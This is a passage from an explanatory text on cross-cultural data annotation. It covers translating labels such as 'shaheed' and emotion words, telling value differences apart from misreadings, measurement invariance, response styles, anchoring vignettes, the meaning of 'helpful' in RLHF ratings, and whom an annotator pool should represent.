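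Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators from the other two countries label some of each dialect's comments. To distinguish differences in values from misunderstandings, they would also need to check how the annotators interpreted the comments, for example by asking them to paraphrase a sample.

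## What happens when the label itself has no exact equivalent in another language?

Annotators can understand a text and still struggle to label it because a category or key word in the guidelines has no exact equivalent in their language. Meta had this problem with the Arabic word "shaheed". It removed any post that used the word for someone on its list of terrorists and other dangerous people, because it took "shaheed" to mean "martyr" and considered calling someone a martyr to be praise. The company believes this word probably led to more removals than any other on its platforms.

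Arabic speakers sometimes use "shaheed" to glorify people who die committing acts of terrorism. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), they also use it for people who die in wars, in accidents or while performing a religious duty, and for victims of terrorism. New Zealand's government called the people killed in the Christchurch shooting "shuhada", the plural of "shaheed". Shaheed is also a first name and surname, and many other languages have borrowed the word.

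The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts that Meta funds to review its moderation. Meta asked for its advice in February 2023, after an internal review had ended without agreement. Meta's rules normally let users report on, neutrally discuss or condemn people it lists as dangerous, but the company didn't apply these exceptions to "shaheed". In one of the Oversight Board's examples, Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the state of a local road if the road's name honoured a listed person as "shaheed".

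The English version of Meta's public rules gave a phrase calling a convicted American terrorist a "martyr" as an example of praise. The Arabic version translated "martyr" as "shaheed". As the Oversight Board points out, this translation isn't necessarily wrong, but one example can't show that the two words always mean the same thing.

Because moderators were applying one simple rule, high agreement between them wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

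### The argument over the ban

The Oversight Board recommended ending the ban. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that called a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had officially designated. Even then, users could report on, neutrally discuss or condemn the person.

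The Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts from after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the uses of "shaheed" described Palestinian casualties. This is good evidence that most uses of the word are innocent. But the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta had been removing posts that applied the word to members of Hamas, so the review provides little evidence about the posts that the ban covered.

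CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, found the opposite problem. Its analysts examined 300 Facebook posts that contained "shaheed" and that it had already flagged as probably antisemitic, and found posts praising members of dangerous organisations that Meta had failed to remove. This sample can't show how common such praise is, but it supports the main objection in CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), that the Board was relying on Meta's other rules against glorifying violence even though Meta enforced them badly. CyberWell accepts that the word has legitimate uses.

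Some Board members also disagreed with the majority. A few wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, which may help them recruit. Others noted that nobody had adequate data on the harm from the word or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Without better data, the choice depended mostly on which mistake seemed worse, and the majority thought that the damage to free expression was tangible and outweighed the possible harm from normalising terrorism.

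Meta had proposed six signs of violence, including military language and references to looting. Its staff labelled real posts from places where people often use "shaheed" before the company agreed, in July 2024, to use only the three signs on the Board's list. Meta reported that these three caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, but gave no figures (Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024)). It also declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, so outsiders can't check whether Arabic moderation has improved. SMEX, a digital rights group, called Meta's response vague and criticised the company for still keeping its list of dangerous people secret.

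The number of daily posts containing "shaheed" with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) presents this as the impact of the new rule, but Israel also killed the leader of Hezbollah in late September 2024 and the leader of Hamas in October, and both deaths would have led many people to use the word. The figure also doesn't distinguish news reports and mourning from praise.

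### Definitions of hate speech

Translators can usually find a phrase for "hate speech", but that phrase may not cover the same things. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers. It used componential analysis, which breaks a meaning into parts and marks each as present or absent. The parts were the target of the speech, its intention and the act itself.

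For example, a statement that calls collectivists by a slur for gay men counts as hate speech under a definition that covers sexual orientation and political opinion, but not under one that leaves out both.

A similar mismatch affects a real dataset. In 2019 Mulki and colleagues labelled tweets in Levantine Arabic, which is spoken in Syria, Jordan and Israel, among other places. They took their definition of hate speech from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. Korre and colleagues compared that definition with the three countries' laws.

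| Source of definition | Characteristics it names | Intentions and acts it names |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine dataset | Race, colour, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation | Disparaging |
| Israeli law | Race, colour, ethnicity, religion | Humiliation, degradation, hostility, persecution |
| Jordanian law | Race, ethnicity, religion | Prejudice, hate, conflict, violence, terrorism |
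| Syrian law | Race | None beyond race |

A tweet that disparages women is hate speech under the dataset's definition but not under any of these laws. Korre and colleagues suggest consulting a country's legislation to find out what counts as hate speech in its culture. That could be misleading, because laws describe what a state prohibits, and many Syrians may find an insult to women hateful even if the law doesn't mention it.

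The collection is also less culturally varied than you would expect from its size. Of the 493 definitions, 278 come from platform rules, which are mostly the same texts in different languages. More than half of the research papers use definitions from other papers, laws or platforms.

Translation may even have created some of the differences. The annotators who broke down the definitions treated "harm" and "hurt" as separate components, because the words have different roots. They worked entirely in English, so two laws with the same meaning could appear to differ because their translators chose different synonyms.

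It is unclear how much these differences affect labels. Korre and colleagues had language models apply the definitions, but didn't test human annotators. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a short definition hardly changed how much annotators agreed, perhaps because they kept using their own idea of hate speech. Replacing one short definition with another might therefore change few labels unless the guidelines also explain how to apply it.

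### Emotion words in use

Emotion labels are harder to define than hate speech, so annotators depend more on the everyday meaning of each word. In *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?*, Celen, van Rijn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use translated words in the same way. They played pop songs from Brazil, South Korea and the United States to listeners in all three countries, who described the songs in their own language. Other participants judged which of these words described emotions, and the researchers kept the top 50 in each language.

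New listeners then rated how well the words fitted 60 songs, 20 from each country. If two words mean the same thing, songs that score high on one should also score high on the other. The researchers measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they move in opposite directions.

| Word | English translation | Correlation with the English word |
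|---|---|---|
| romântica (Portuguese) | romantic | 0.82 |
| seulpeun (Korean) | sad | 0.73 |
| yeoljeongjeok (Korean) | passionate | 0.05 |
| emocionante (Portuguese) | exciting | −0.50 |

Noise in the ratings can't explain the last two results. Koreans' ratings for "yeoljeongjeok" correlated at 0.49 with one another, and Americans' ratings for "passionate" at 0.60. With ratings this noisy, two words with exactly the same meaning would correlate at about 0.54 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.60), far above the observed 0.05. For "emocionante" and "exciting", the same calculation gives 0.65.

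The translations may explain part of the problem. Celen and colleagues describe them as dictionary translations but got them from ChatGPT. A good Portuguese dictionary also translates "emocionante" as "moving", which suits a sad ballad better than a dance track. The problem may therefore be mainly that English has two equivalents rather than none, and a list of single-word labels allows only one.

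Most translations worked better than these. The average correlation was 0.61 for the Korean words and 0.59 for the Portuguese. Celen and colleagues call these averages low, but noise would keep them below 1 even if every translation were perfect.

### Shared guidelines, local interpretation

Researchers who label data in many languages often write one set of guidelines and adapt it. In *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, a competition to detect polarisation (hostility and division between social or political groups) in over 110,000 texts in 22 languages, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) wrote the guidelines in English, then translated and culturally adapted them for each language. Annotators decided whether a text was polarised, which kind of division it involved (such as political or religious) and how it expressed hostility, for example through stereotypes or dehumanising language.

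Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.10 in German and 0.13 in Burmese to 0.83 in Khmer. Naseem and colleagues attribute these differences partly to cultural and political context and to terms that may have no direct equivalent. But English, which needed no translation, scored only 0.39, lower than at least 14 of the other 21 languages, so translation is unlikely to be the main reason for low agreement.

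The languages also differed in their texts and annotators. Some texts came from existing datasets of toxic or hateful posts. The researchers used crowd workers for some languages and trained community members for others. The choice of statistic also mattered, since Urdu scored 0.29 on one measure and 0.70 on another.

High agreement wouldn't prove that the label had translated well, either. Khmer annotators could agree with one another almost perfectly about a different concept from the one English annotators have in mind. The researchers would need bilingual annotators or texts that both groups had labelled to detect the difference.

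In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) gave local annotators a larger role. They collected 3,200 YouTube comments from each of three countries: India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three reviewers familiar with each country checked a list of words used to find comments about gender, corrected the translations and added local slang. Three annotators from each country then labelled all of its comments, using shared definitions that the researchers had tested and revised in a pilot.

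The annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender. If it did, they labelled its attitude as negative, positive or neutral, or said they were unsure.

| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, whether gender is mentioned | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, attitude | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Gender-related comments with no majority on attitude | 1.0% | 3.1% | 18.9% |

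Some of the difficult comments contained phrases like "nwanyi oma" (Igbo for "good woman"), "big boy" and "man must hustle". The guidelines counted restrictive gender norms as negative, even in a friendly comment. An annotator who read "good woman" as a compliment would choose positive, but one who thought it praised her for conforming to a gender norm would choose negative. The phrase can express both praise and a social expectation, but the categories require annotators to separate them.

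This can't explain all of the disagreement in Nigeria, because the annotators there also disagreed more about whether a comment mentioned gender at all. The three annotators in each country didn't know every language in the comments, so some may have misunderstood the text. They also saw each comment without the video or the surrounding discussion.

Koch and colleagues also tested whether labels from two countries could train a model for the third. On attitude, the model scored 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for a model trained on all three countries. So the labels weren't interchangeable for training, even though the definitions were shared. But the comments also differed in language and slang, so the lower score may not mean that annotators interpreted the definitions differently.

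### How to translate annotation guidelines

Survey researchers have the same problem when they translate questionnaires, and annotation projects can borrow their methods. A careful translation would go roughly as follows:

1. The researchers explain the purpose of each label and describe cases that should fall just inside and just outside it. A translator who sees only the word "exciting" can't tell whether it includes "moving".
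2. Two native speakers translate the guidelines separately. If they choose different words for a label, it probably has no obvious equivalent.
3. The translators compare versions with someone who knows the annotation task. They agree on a wording and record the alternatives they rejected. If no single word fits, they use a short description.
4. An interviewer asks several people like the future annotators to explain each label in their own words, give an example and think aloud while labelling a few items.
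5. Local reviewers replace the translated examples with ones that test the same distinction in their own setting.
6. A small group labels a trial batch, and the researchers revise the guidelines. If a revision changes what a label means, they also update the other languages.

The interviews are especially important because translators can agree on a word that annotators will misunderstand. Some projects instead check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language. That check could easily miss the problem with "emocionante", because the second translator might translate it back as "exciting". An interviewer who asked Brazilians to name an "emocionante" song would be more likely to notice the problem.

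Steps 4 and 5 might also have helped Meta. Arabic speakers asked to explain "shaheed" would probably have mentioned accident victims or dead relatives, and a local reviewer could have replaced the translated "martyr" example with a phrase that was clearly praise. The process takes time, though, since even five interviews per language would mean 110 for a project with 22 languages.

### Local categories or shared ones?

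Careful translation can't help if communities divide up the subject differently. Researchers can let each community create its own categories, which should fit its judgments better but are harder to compare across communities. When Celen and colleagues did this for music, only 22 of the 50 Korean words and 26 of the 50 Portuguese words had a direct translation on the English list.

The researchers could still compare the other words, because listeners in all three countries had rated the same songs. They could match words with similar ratings without a dictionary. The ratings also divided the words from all three languages into two broad groups, one mostly positive and one mostly negative. But this method needs far more data than ordinary labelling. With 60 songs, 50 words and an average of 17 ratings for each combination, it takes about 51,000 ratings per country.

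An easier compromise is to have annotators use local labels and then assign each one to a broader shared category. This loses some detail, as when Belay and colleagues counted shame as guilt in their study of everyday events. If researchers also publish the original labels, others can undo such a decision.

The choice also depends on what the labels are for. A company that enforces one policy everywhere needs shared categories, even if they fit some languages badly. A researcher who wants to know what Syrians consider hateful can start with Syrian categories, but can't directly compare the resulting share of hateful posts with an American figure. Even with shared categories, that comparison is valid only if the categories measure the same thing in both countries, a condition called measurement invariance.

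## Do different labels show different values?

Two communities can label a post differently even if they hold the same moral values. They may disagree about its likely effects, understand the post or the question differently, or use the rating scale differently. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they can attribute different labels to different values.

### Five explanations for one gap

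Suppose annotators in two countries rate the post "If a man insults your family, hit him" on a scale from 1 (not at all offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). The average rating is 2 in Country A and 4 in Country B.

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | People in A think a man should defend his family's honour by force. People in B think violence over words is wrong. | The gap remains when both groups agree on the facts and on what the post and the question mean, and use the scale in the same way. |
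| Different beliefs about the facts | People in B believe that posts like this lead to killings. People in A believe that nobody acts on them. | The groups predict different consequences, and the gap shrinks when both see the same evidence. |
| Different readings of the post | People in A recognise a famous line from a comedy. People in B take it as advice. | The groups paraphrase the post differently, and the gap shrinks when B's annotators learn where the line comes from. |
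| Different readings of the question | People in A take "offensive" to mean rude, and the post contains no rude words. People in B take it to mean harmful. | The groups agree when researchers ask separately whether the post is rude and whether it is harmful. |
| Different use of the scale | Both groups dislike the post equally, but people in A avoid high numbers. | People in A also give lower ratings on unrelated questions, and both groups rank the post in the same place among others. |

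A difference in values is the hardest of these explanations to establish, because it mostly requires ruling out the others, and several can apply at once. Majority labels alone provide almost none of the evidence in the right-hand column, so researchers have to collect it separately. Some of the reasons given for disagreements in CREHate and Multi3Hate, such as not knowing about a local law or event, concern how annotators understood the post.

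Researchers can break a labelling question into parts to find out how annotators are interpreting it. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, did this for hate speech. They collected 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers and had ten experts sort the resulting themes into categories. They produced 39 statements for annotators to rate. Some are partly about facts, such as "This post refers to rumors that are untrue." Others are closer to values, such as "This post shows a lack of respect for others." If two communities agree about the rumours but not about the respect, a difference in factual beliefs is less likely to explain their different labels.

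The 170 people who tested the statements rated only one hateful post and one harmless one. Sang and Stanton found that the ratings were related to annotators' final labels and to traits such as age and personality, but two posts are too few to show which aspects of hate speech usually divide people.

### When people judge different acts

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker pointed out that people who seem to disagree about an act may understand it differently. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* summarises his argument, which uses lending money at interest as its main example. In biblical times this was the sin of usury, but today it is routine. Duncker explained that early borrowers were usually in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers invest the money to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to receive a share.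 People in the two periods were therefore judging "two different meanings of money-lending".

Solomon Asch argued in 1952 that ethical relativism depends on people judging the same situation in opposite ways. If they understand the situation differently, their opposed judgments aren't evidence of different moral principles. Duncker proposed that opposed judgments generally do come from different understandings, and that people who understood an act the same way would also value it the same way.

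In a 1985 study of a questionnaire that asks people to rank values by importance, Ragsdale similarly found that people who ranked equality first tended to mean something different by it from people who ranked it last.

Duncker's argument fits some of the disagreements between annotators well. German annotators who remembered the assaults in Cologne may have seen a different joke in the New Year meme than annotators elsewhere did. But his broader claim is hard to test, because people's descriptions of an act often include their judgment of it. One person may call a loan "exploitation" and another call it "investment" because they value it differently. A researcher who counts every such difference as a difference in meaning will never find a disagreement about values. A fair test needs a neutral description of the act that both sides accept.

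Even then, people may not agree on what counts as neutral. Ragsdale uses abortion as a modern example of Duncker's point, since its opponents generally believe the foetus is fully human and its supporters generally don't. But this is partly a moral question. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, lists the foetus's moral status among the disagreements that, according to relativists, can't be explained by societies applying the same values in different conditions.

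### Disagreement that survives shared understanding

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for people who agreed on the facts but still judged an act differently. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) describes his 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

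Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought that animals felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering. The Hopi believed neither, and they seemed to consider animals closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude". He warned that fieldwork rarely allows much confidence in such conclusions, and he could rule out only the explanations he had thought of.

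Doris and Stich also discuss experiments that Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen reported in 1996 on the "culture of honor" in the American South, where many people think a man should answer an insult with force. The researchers sent letters to hundreds of employers around the country, supposedly from a 27-year-old job seeker with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who had laughed at him, claimed to be sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money.

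In the 112 replies analysed, Southern employers responded more sympathetically to the killer than Northern employers did, but the two regions responded similarly to the thief. The theft letter makes the result much more convincing, because if Southerners were simply politer to strangers, they would have been warmer towards the thief too.

Doris and Stich argue that Northerners and Southerners probably agree about what happened in the bar and disagree about what an insult justifies. They also reject self-interest and irrationality, two other common explanations for moral disagreement. Self-interest is unlikely because the employers were judging a stranger, and people can apply an honour code to everyone equally. To show that Southerners were irrational, a critic would need evidence of faulty reasoning other than the attitude in dispute.

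Duncker might answer that an insult means different things in the two regions. Nisbett and Cohen traced the honour culture to herding communities with weak law enforcement, where an insult also threatened a man's livelihood because ignoring it might make him look too weak to protect his animals. But herding has almost disappeared from the South and police are widely available, so this threat no longer explains the attitude. Southerners who back down may still face social penalties that Northerners don't, so Duncker's explanation may be partly right. On balance, the letters are good evidence of a difference in values, though they come from a single experiment with few replies.

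Smyth (2019) argues more generally in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* that ignorance of facts rarely explains serious moral disagreement. In the eighteenth century, for example, crowds cheered as executioners tortured people to death in public, and they could hardly have failed to notice the suffering.

Smyth also warns against explanations that only restate the disagreement, such as calling a community irrational because it holds the disputed belief. Explanations of labels can have the same problem. Saying that Germans chose "neutral" because of German culture explains little unless researchers identify the relevant part of the culture and measure it separately, as Davani and colleagues tried to do with their questionnaire on moral concerns.

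### Can opposed labels both be correct?

Suppose researchers have ruled out every misunderstanding, and most annotators in Country B still call the post offensive while most in Country A don't. Whether one group is mistaken depends partly on what "offensive" means. If it means "likely to upset people here", both groups can be right, because they are describing different audiences. CREHate's annotators may have understood their task partly this way, since the instructions asked them to consider how other people in their country would see each post.

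The philosophical dispute begins when "offensive" means that the post is morally wrong. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever any community thinks, so they hold that at most one of the groups is right. They then have to explain how the other group went wrong, for example through false beliefs or bias. Smyth adds that they must also explain why their own community's judgments are more reliable.

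Realists don't have to take this position on every label. Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realism only requires some moral truths to be objective. A realist could believe that cruelty is wrong everywhere but that whether a joke is offensive depends on the audience.

Relativists believe that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a group's standards, so both labels could be correct. But relativists disagree about what the labels mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) distinguishes two views with different implications for annotators.

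Contextualists think the meaning of a moral word depends on who uses it. "Offensive" might mean "offensive by our standards", much as "here" means a different place in London and Lagos. If so, annotators who label the same item differently don't necessarily contradict one another. Tersman's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* describes how a relativist could use this idea to deny that the two sides genuinely disagree. This denial is hard to accept if the annotators think they are arguing about the same thing.

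Defenders of faultless disagreement try to avoid this problem by arguing that both sides can mean the same thing by "offensive" and really disagree without either being mistaken. Some relativists explain this by saying that the same claim can be true or false depending on the standards used to assess it.

| View | Can both labels be correct? | Do the annotators disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism about offensiveness | No | Yes |
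| Contextualism | Yes | No |
| Faultless disagreement | Yes, relative to different standards | Yes |

Relativists also have to decide whose standards count. If the standards of the person judging count, annotators in B should judge a post from A by their own norms. If the standards of the person being judged count, annotators in B should use A's norms, and a developer would have a reason to send the post to annotators in A even if annotators in B understood it.

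Moral realists and relativists can accept the same dataset, so the labels can't show which view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even widespread moral disagreement wouldn't prove relativism, because people might be able to resolve it by reasoning.

Experiments have tested whether ordinary people think that two people who disagree about a moral claim can both be right. Participants are more likely to say that only one can be right when the claim is about robbery than when it is about abortion. They are also more likely to say this when the two people share a culture than when they come from very different ones. Annotators may therefore see a different label as a mistake if it comes from someone in their own culture, but as legitimate if it comes from someone in a very different one. These experiments don't show whether both labels are actually correct.

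### Measurement invariance

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can disagree only if they also agree about a great deal. If foreigners seemed to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". Similarly, if a panel labelled birthday greetings offensive and slurs harmless, researchers should first check the translation of "offensive". Critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree". On this view, people can mean the same thing by a moral word and still apply it very differently, so large disagreements don't necessarily indicate a mistranslation.

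Survey researchers can look for this kind of problem statistically. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying opinion give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, writes this as:

E[Y | θ, G] = E[Y | θ]

Here Y is a person's answer, θ is the underlying opinion and G is the group. The equation means that if you know someone's opinion, knowing their group doesn't change the answer you should expect. Padgett also requires the answers to vary by the same amount in each group.

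Suppose θ measures how strongly someone objects to a post, and that people turn this opinion into a rating as follows:

Country A: rating = 1 + 0.5 × θ

Country B: rating = 2 + 0.5 × θ

A person with θ = 4 will give a rating of 3 in A and 4 in B, even though the two people have the same opinion. Comparing national averages would therefore be misleading. Researchers could still compare how much worse people in each country find one post than another, because the same change in θ raises ratings by the same amount in both. If the multiplier of 0.5 also differed between countries, that comparison would also be misleading.

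Researchers can't observe θ, so they usually estimate it from several questions about the same thing:

1. Annotators in both countries answer related questions about each post, such as whether it is insulting, demeaning or disrespectful.
2. A statistical model estimates each person's underlying opinion from all the answers.
3. The researchers fit one version of the model in which each question works identically in both countries, and another in which it can work differently.
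4. If the second version fits much better, at least one question isn't comparable. The researchers can then identify it and remove or reword it.

It is hard to tell from most annotation data whether different labels show different values, because annotators usually answer only one question about each post. Padgett illustrates this with a survey question about happiness. Indonesians gave higher answers than people in most other countries, but one question isn't enough to tell whether they were happier or just tended to choose higher answers. Padgett proposes a way to look for differences with one question, but recommends using several whenever possible.

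Having annotators rate many posts helps only partly. It can reveal a post on which Country B's ratings depart from their usual pattern. But if B's ratings are higher on every post, its annotators may be stricter or may just prefer higher numbers. Even an unusual rating on one post is ambiguous, because annotators in B may have misunderstood the post or may care more about its subject. A failed test therefore shows that the ratings aren't directly comparable but doesn't explain why.

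### Response style

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people prefer high numbers, which researchers call acquiescence, and others prefer low numbers. Some often choose the ends of the scale, while others stay near the middle. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) found similar habits in people who answered with a slider, so replacing a five-point scale with a continuous one doesn't remove them. Yes-or-no labels offer no choice between the ends and the middle, but each annotator must still decide how bad a post has to be to get a "yes".

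Simple indices can measure some of these habits. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, asked 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate short pieces of music for qualities such as sweetness, sadness and heat. Each person gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers used each person's average rating as an index of acquiescence and their share of 1s and 5s as one of extreme responding.

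The average is a reasonable index of response style here because the qualities included opposites. A listener who rates the same music as happy, sad, hot and cold probably tends to give high ratings in general. The index would work less well for hate speech, because an annotator with a high average may find more posts hateful. Minusa and colleagues point out that simple indices can't separate response style from the opinions people are trying to express.

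Spanio and colleagues then adjusted each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. After this, the overall difference between countries disappeared. They conclude that much of the apparent cultural difference came from how people used the scale.

That conclusion is too strong. The adjustment sets every person's average to zero, so it would remove any overall difference between countries, even if listeners in one country really did experience the music more intensely. Spanio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their methods, explaining that only the remaining patterns are informative.

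In one such pattern that remained, listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called harsh, dissonant music sour, while listeners in Argentina mostly called it bitter. A general preference for high or low numbers can't explain this difference. But the listeners answered in different languages, so they could have heard the same thing and used the words for "sour" and "bitter" differently.

### Anchoring vignettes

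People may also use a scale differently because they have different standards. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni but might seem destitute to a Kuwaiti. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a method for correcting such differences. Respondents rate themselves and short descriptions of hypothetical people, called anchoring vignettes. Researchers then compare each respondent's self-rating with the same respondent's vignette ratings.

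The correction can reverse a result. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico about political efficacy, meaning how much influence they had over their government. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than the Mexican respondents did. But according to *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a blog post about the method, the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as influence. After the correction, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher.

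Annotation researchers could use reference posts as vignettes. In this invented example, one annotator from Country A and two from Country B rate three reference posts and then the post about hitting a man, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Post | Annotator from A | First annotator from B | Second annotator from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a colleague's idea silly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mocks a colleague's accent | 2 | 3 | 3 |
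| Calls an ethnic group vermin | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| "If a man insults your family, hit him" | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Position relative to the vignettes | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A post can take seven positions relative to the three vignettes, from 1 (less offensive than the mildest) to 7 (more offensive than the worst). Position 4 means the post is as offensive as mocking an accent, and position 5 means it is more offensive than that but less offensive than calling a group vermin. The annotator from A and the first annotator from B gave the post different ratings, but both put it in position 5. The second annotator from B gave it the same rating as the annotator from A but put it in a lower position.

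One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing they are really rating. This is plausible in annotation, because annotators rate posts in both cases. But in a survey, people may judge themselves more generously than the strangers in the vignettes.

Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as representing the same level of whatever the scale measures. In annotation, this requires the communities to agree on how offensive the reference posts are. Suppose instead that people in A and B use the scale in the same way, but people in B find mocking an accent, calling a group vermin and hitting a man more offensive than people in A do. Their ratings could be the same as those in the table. The correction would then remove a real difference in values and make the first two annotators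 appear to agree.

*Slipping anchor?* proposes tests of both assumptions. Its test of vignette equivalence checks only a necessary condition, so vignettes can pass without being equivalent. A simpler check is whether the communities rank the reference posts in the same order. Different rankings would be a warning sign, but matching rankings wouldn't establish equivalence. In the example, the communities rank the posts identically even if people in B find two of them worse.

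Researchers could make the problem less likely, though not eliminate it, by choosing reference posts on subjects that seem uncontroversial in both communities. The vignettes are most useful when other evidence, such as interviews, suggests that people in both see the reference posts the same way.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they ask people which replies are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers too readily treat these judgments as real preferences.

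One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to know whether annotators disagree because they interpret the word differently or because they have different values. Developers should rewrite the question they ask annotators if the interpretations differ, but if the values differ, it may be right to train the chatbot to answer people differently.

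Suppose someone tells a chatbot about losing a job. Annotators in Country A prefer a reply that lists steps for finding another, and annotators in Country B prefer one that offers sympathy. The developer could ask three narrower questions:

- Which reply gives more useful advice?
- Which reply is more comforting?
- Which reply would you rather receive?

If both groups give the same answers to all three questions, they probably understood "helpful" differently. If they agree on the advice and the comfort but would rather receive different replies, they probably have different preferences. A developer who mistakes a different reading for a preference might give people in A a cold list of steps even though they would also prefer sympathy. A developer who makes the opposite mistake might tighten the guidelines until everyone gives the same answer, which would hide a real difference in what people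 want.

Some answers may reflect neither the annotator's interpretation of the item nor their values. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain by any stable preference.

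This kind of check can't detect whether annotators read the question differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests of measurement invariance and interviews with annotators instead. Their own experiments measured only consistency, so they don't show how often annotators read "helpful" differently.

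Removing inconsistent annotators could create new bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. This link between consistency and harm ratings may come partly from how annotators use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If one community gives more moderate ratings than another, filtering for consistency could remove more annotators from the moderate community.

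Readings and values aren't always easy to separate, either. Someone may take "helpful" to mean comforting because they believe people in trouble need comfort more than advice. Their reading then already reflects a value, and Duncker's argument faces the same difficulty. Asking "Which reply would you rather receive?" is still an improvement, because people can answer it without deciding what "helpful" means.

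## Whom should an annotator pool represent, and can such a pool be recruited?

A developer who wants labels to reflect people's judgments has to decide which people to represent. This group, the target population, could be everyone who lives in a country, the people who use the model, or the people an item is aimed at. These groups may label the same item differently, so the choice can affect the dataset's labels.

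### Residents, users or the people targeted

Residents are a natural choice when a decision affects everyone. For example, a large social network's rules on hate speech affect public debate even for people without an account. A sample of residents also resembles an electorate, which makes its labels easier to defend as public opinion.

The main drawback of choosing annotators at random from a country's population is that small groups have little influence. If a minority makes up 2% of the country, a random panel of five will include none of its members about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.904). A larger panel will usually include some, but the other annotators can still outvote them.

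*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) simulated how a panel's makeup affects which language model it picks and whom that model suits. The simulation used ratings of replies from 21 models by about 300 Americans, roughly matched to the census. It repeatedly drew a panel from this sample, found the model the panel rated highest, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole sample at least as well but suited non-white people less well. An average over all residents can therefore look good while a minority is worse off, although the sample is too small to show by how much.

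Other developers may prefer to represent users, since users read the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project that tried to match its annotators to the users of generative AI in each of five countries. Some people may avoid chatbots because chatbots work badly in their language or ignore their values, and a developer who asks only current users won't find out what would make the product useful to non-users.

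The case for asking members of the group an item targets is that they are more likely to know what a slur means, and they bear most of the harm if a hateful post stays online. They are also harmed when a moderator removes a harmless post by someone in the group. But they aren't the only people affected, since removing a post also restricts its author.

Whom a pool should represent depends on what the label will be used to decide. Members of a targeted group are well placed to judge whether a word is an insult. Residents or users have a stronger claim to decide how much offensive speech a platform should tolerate, because they all have to live with the rule. A developer could put the two questions to different people.

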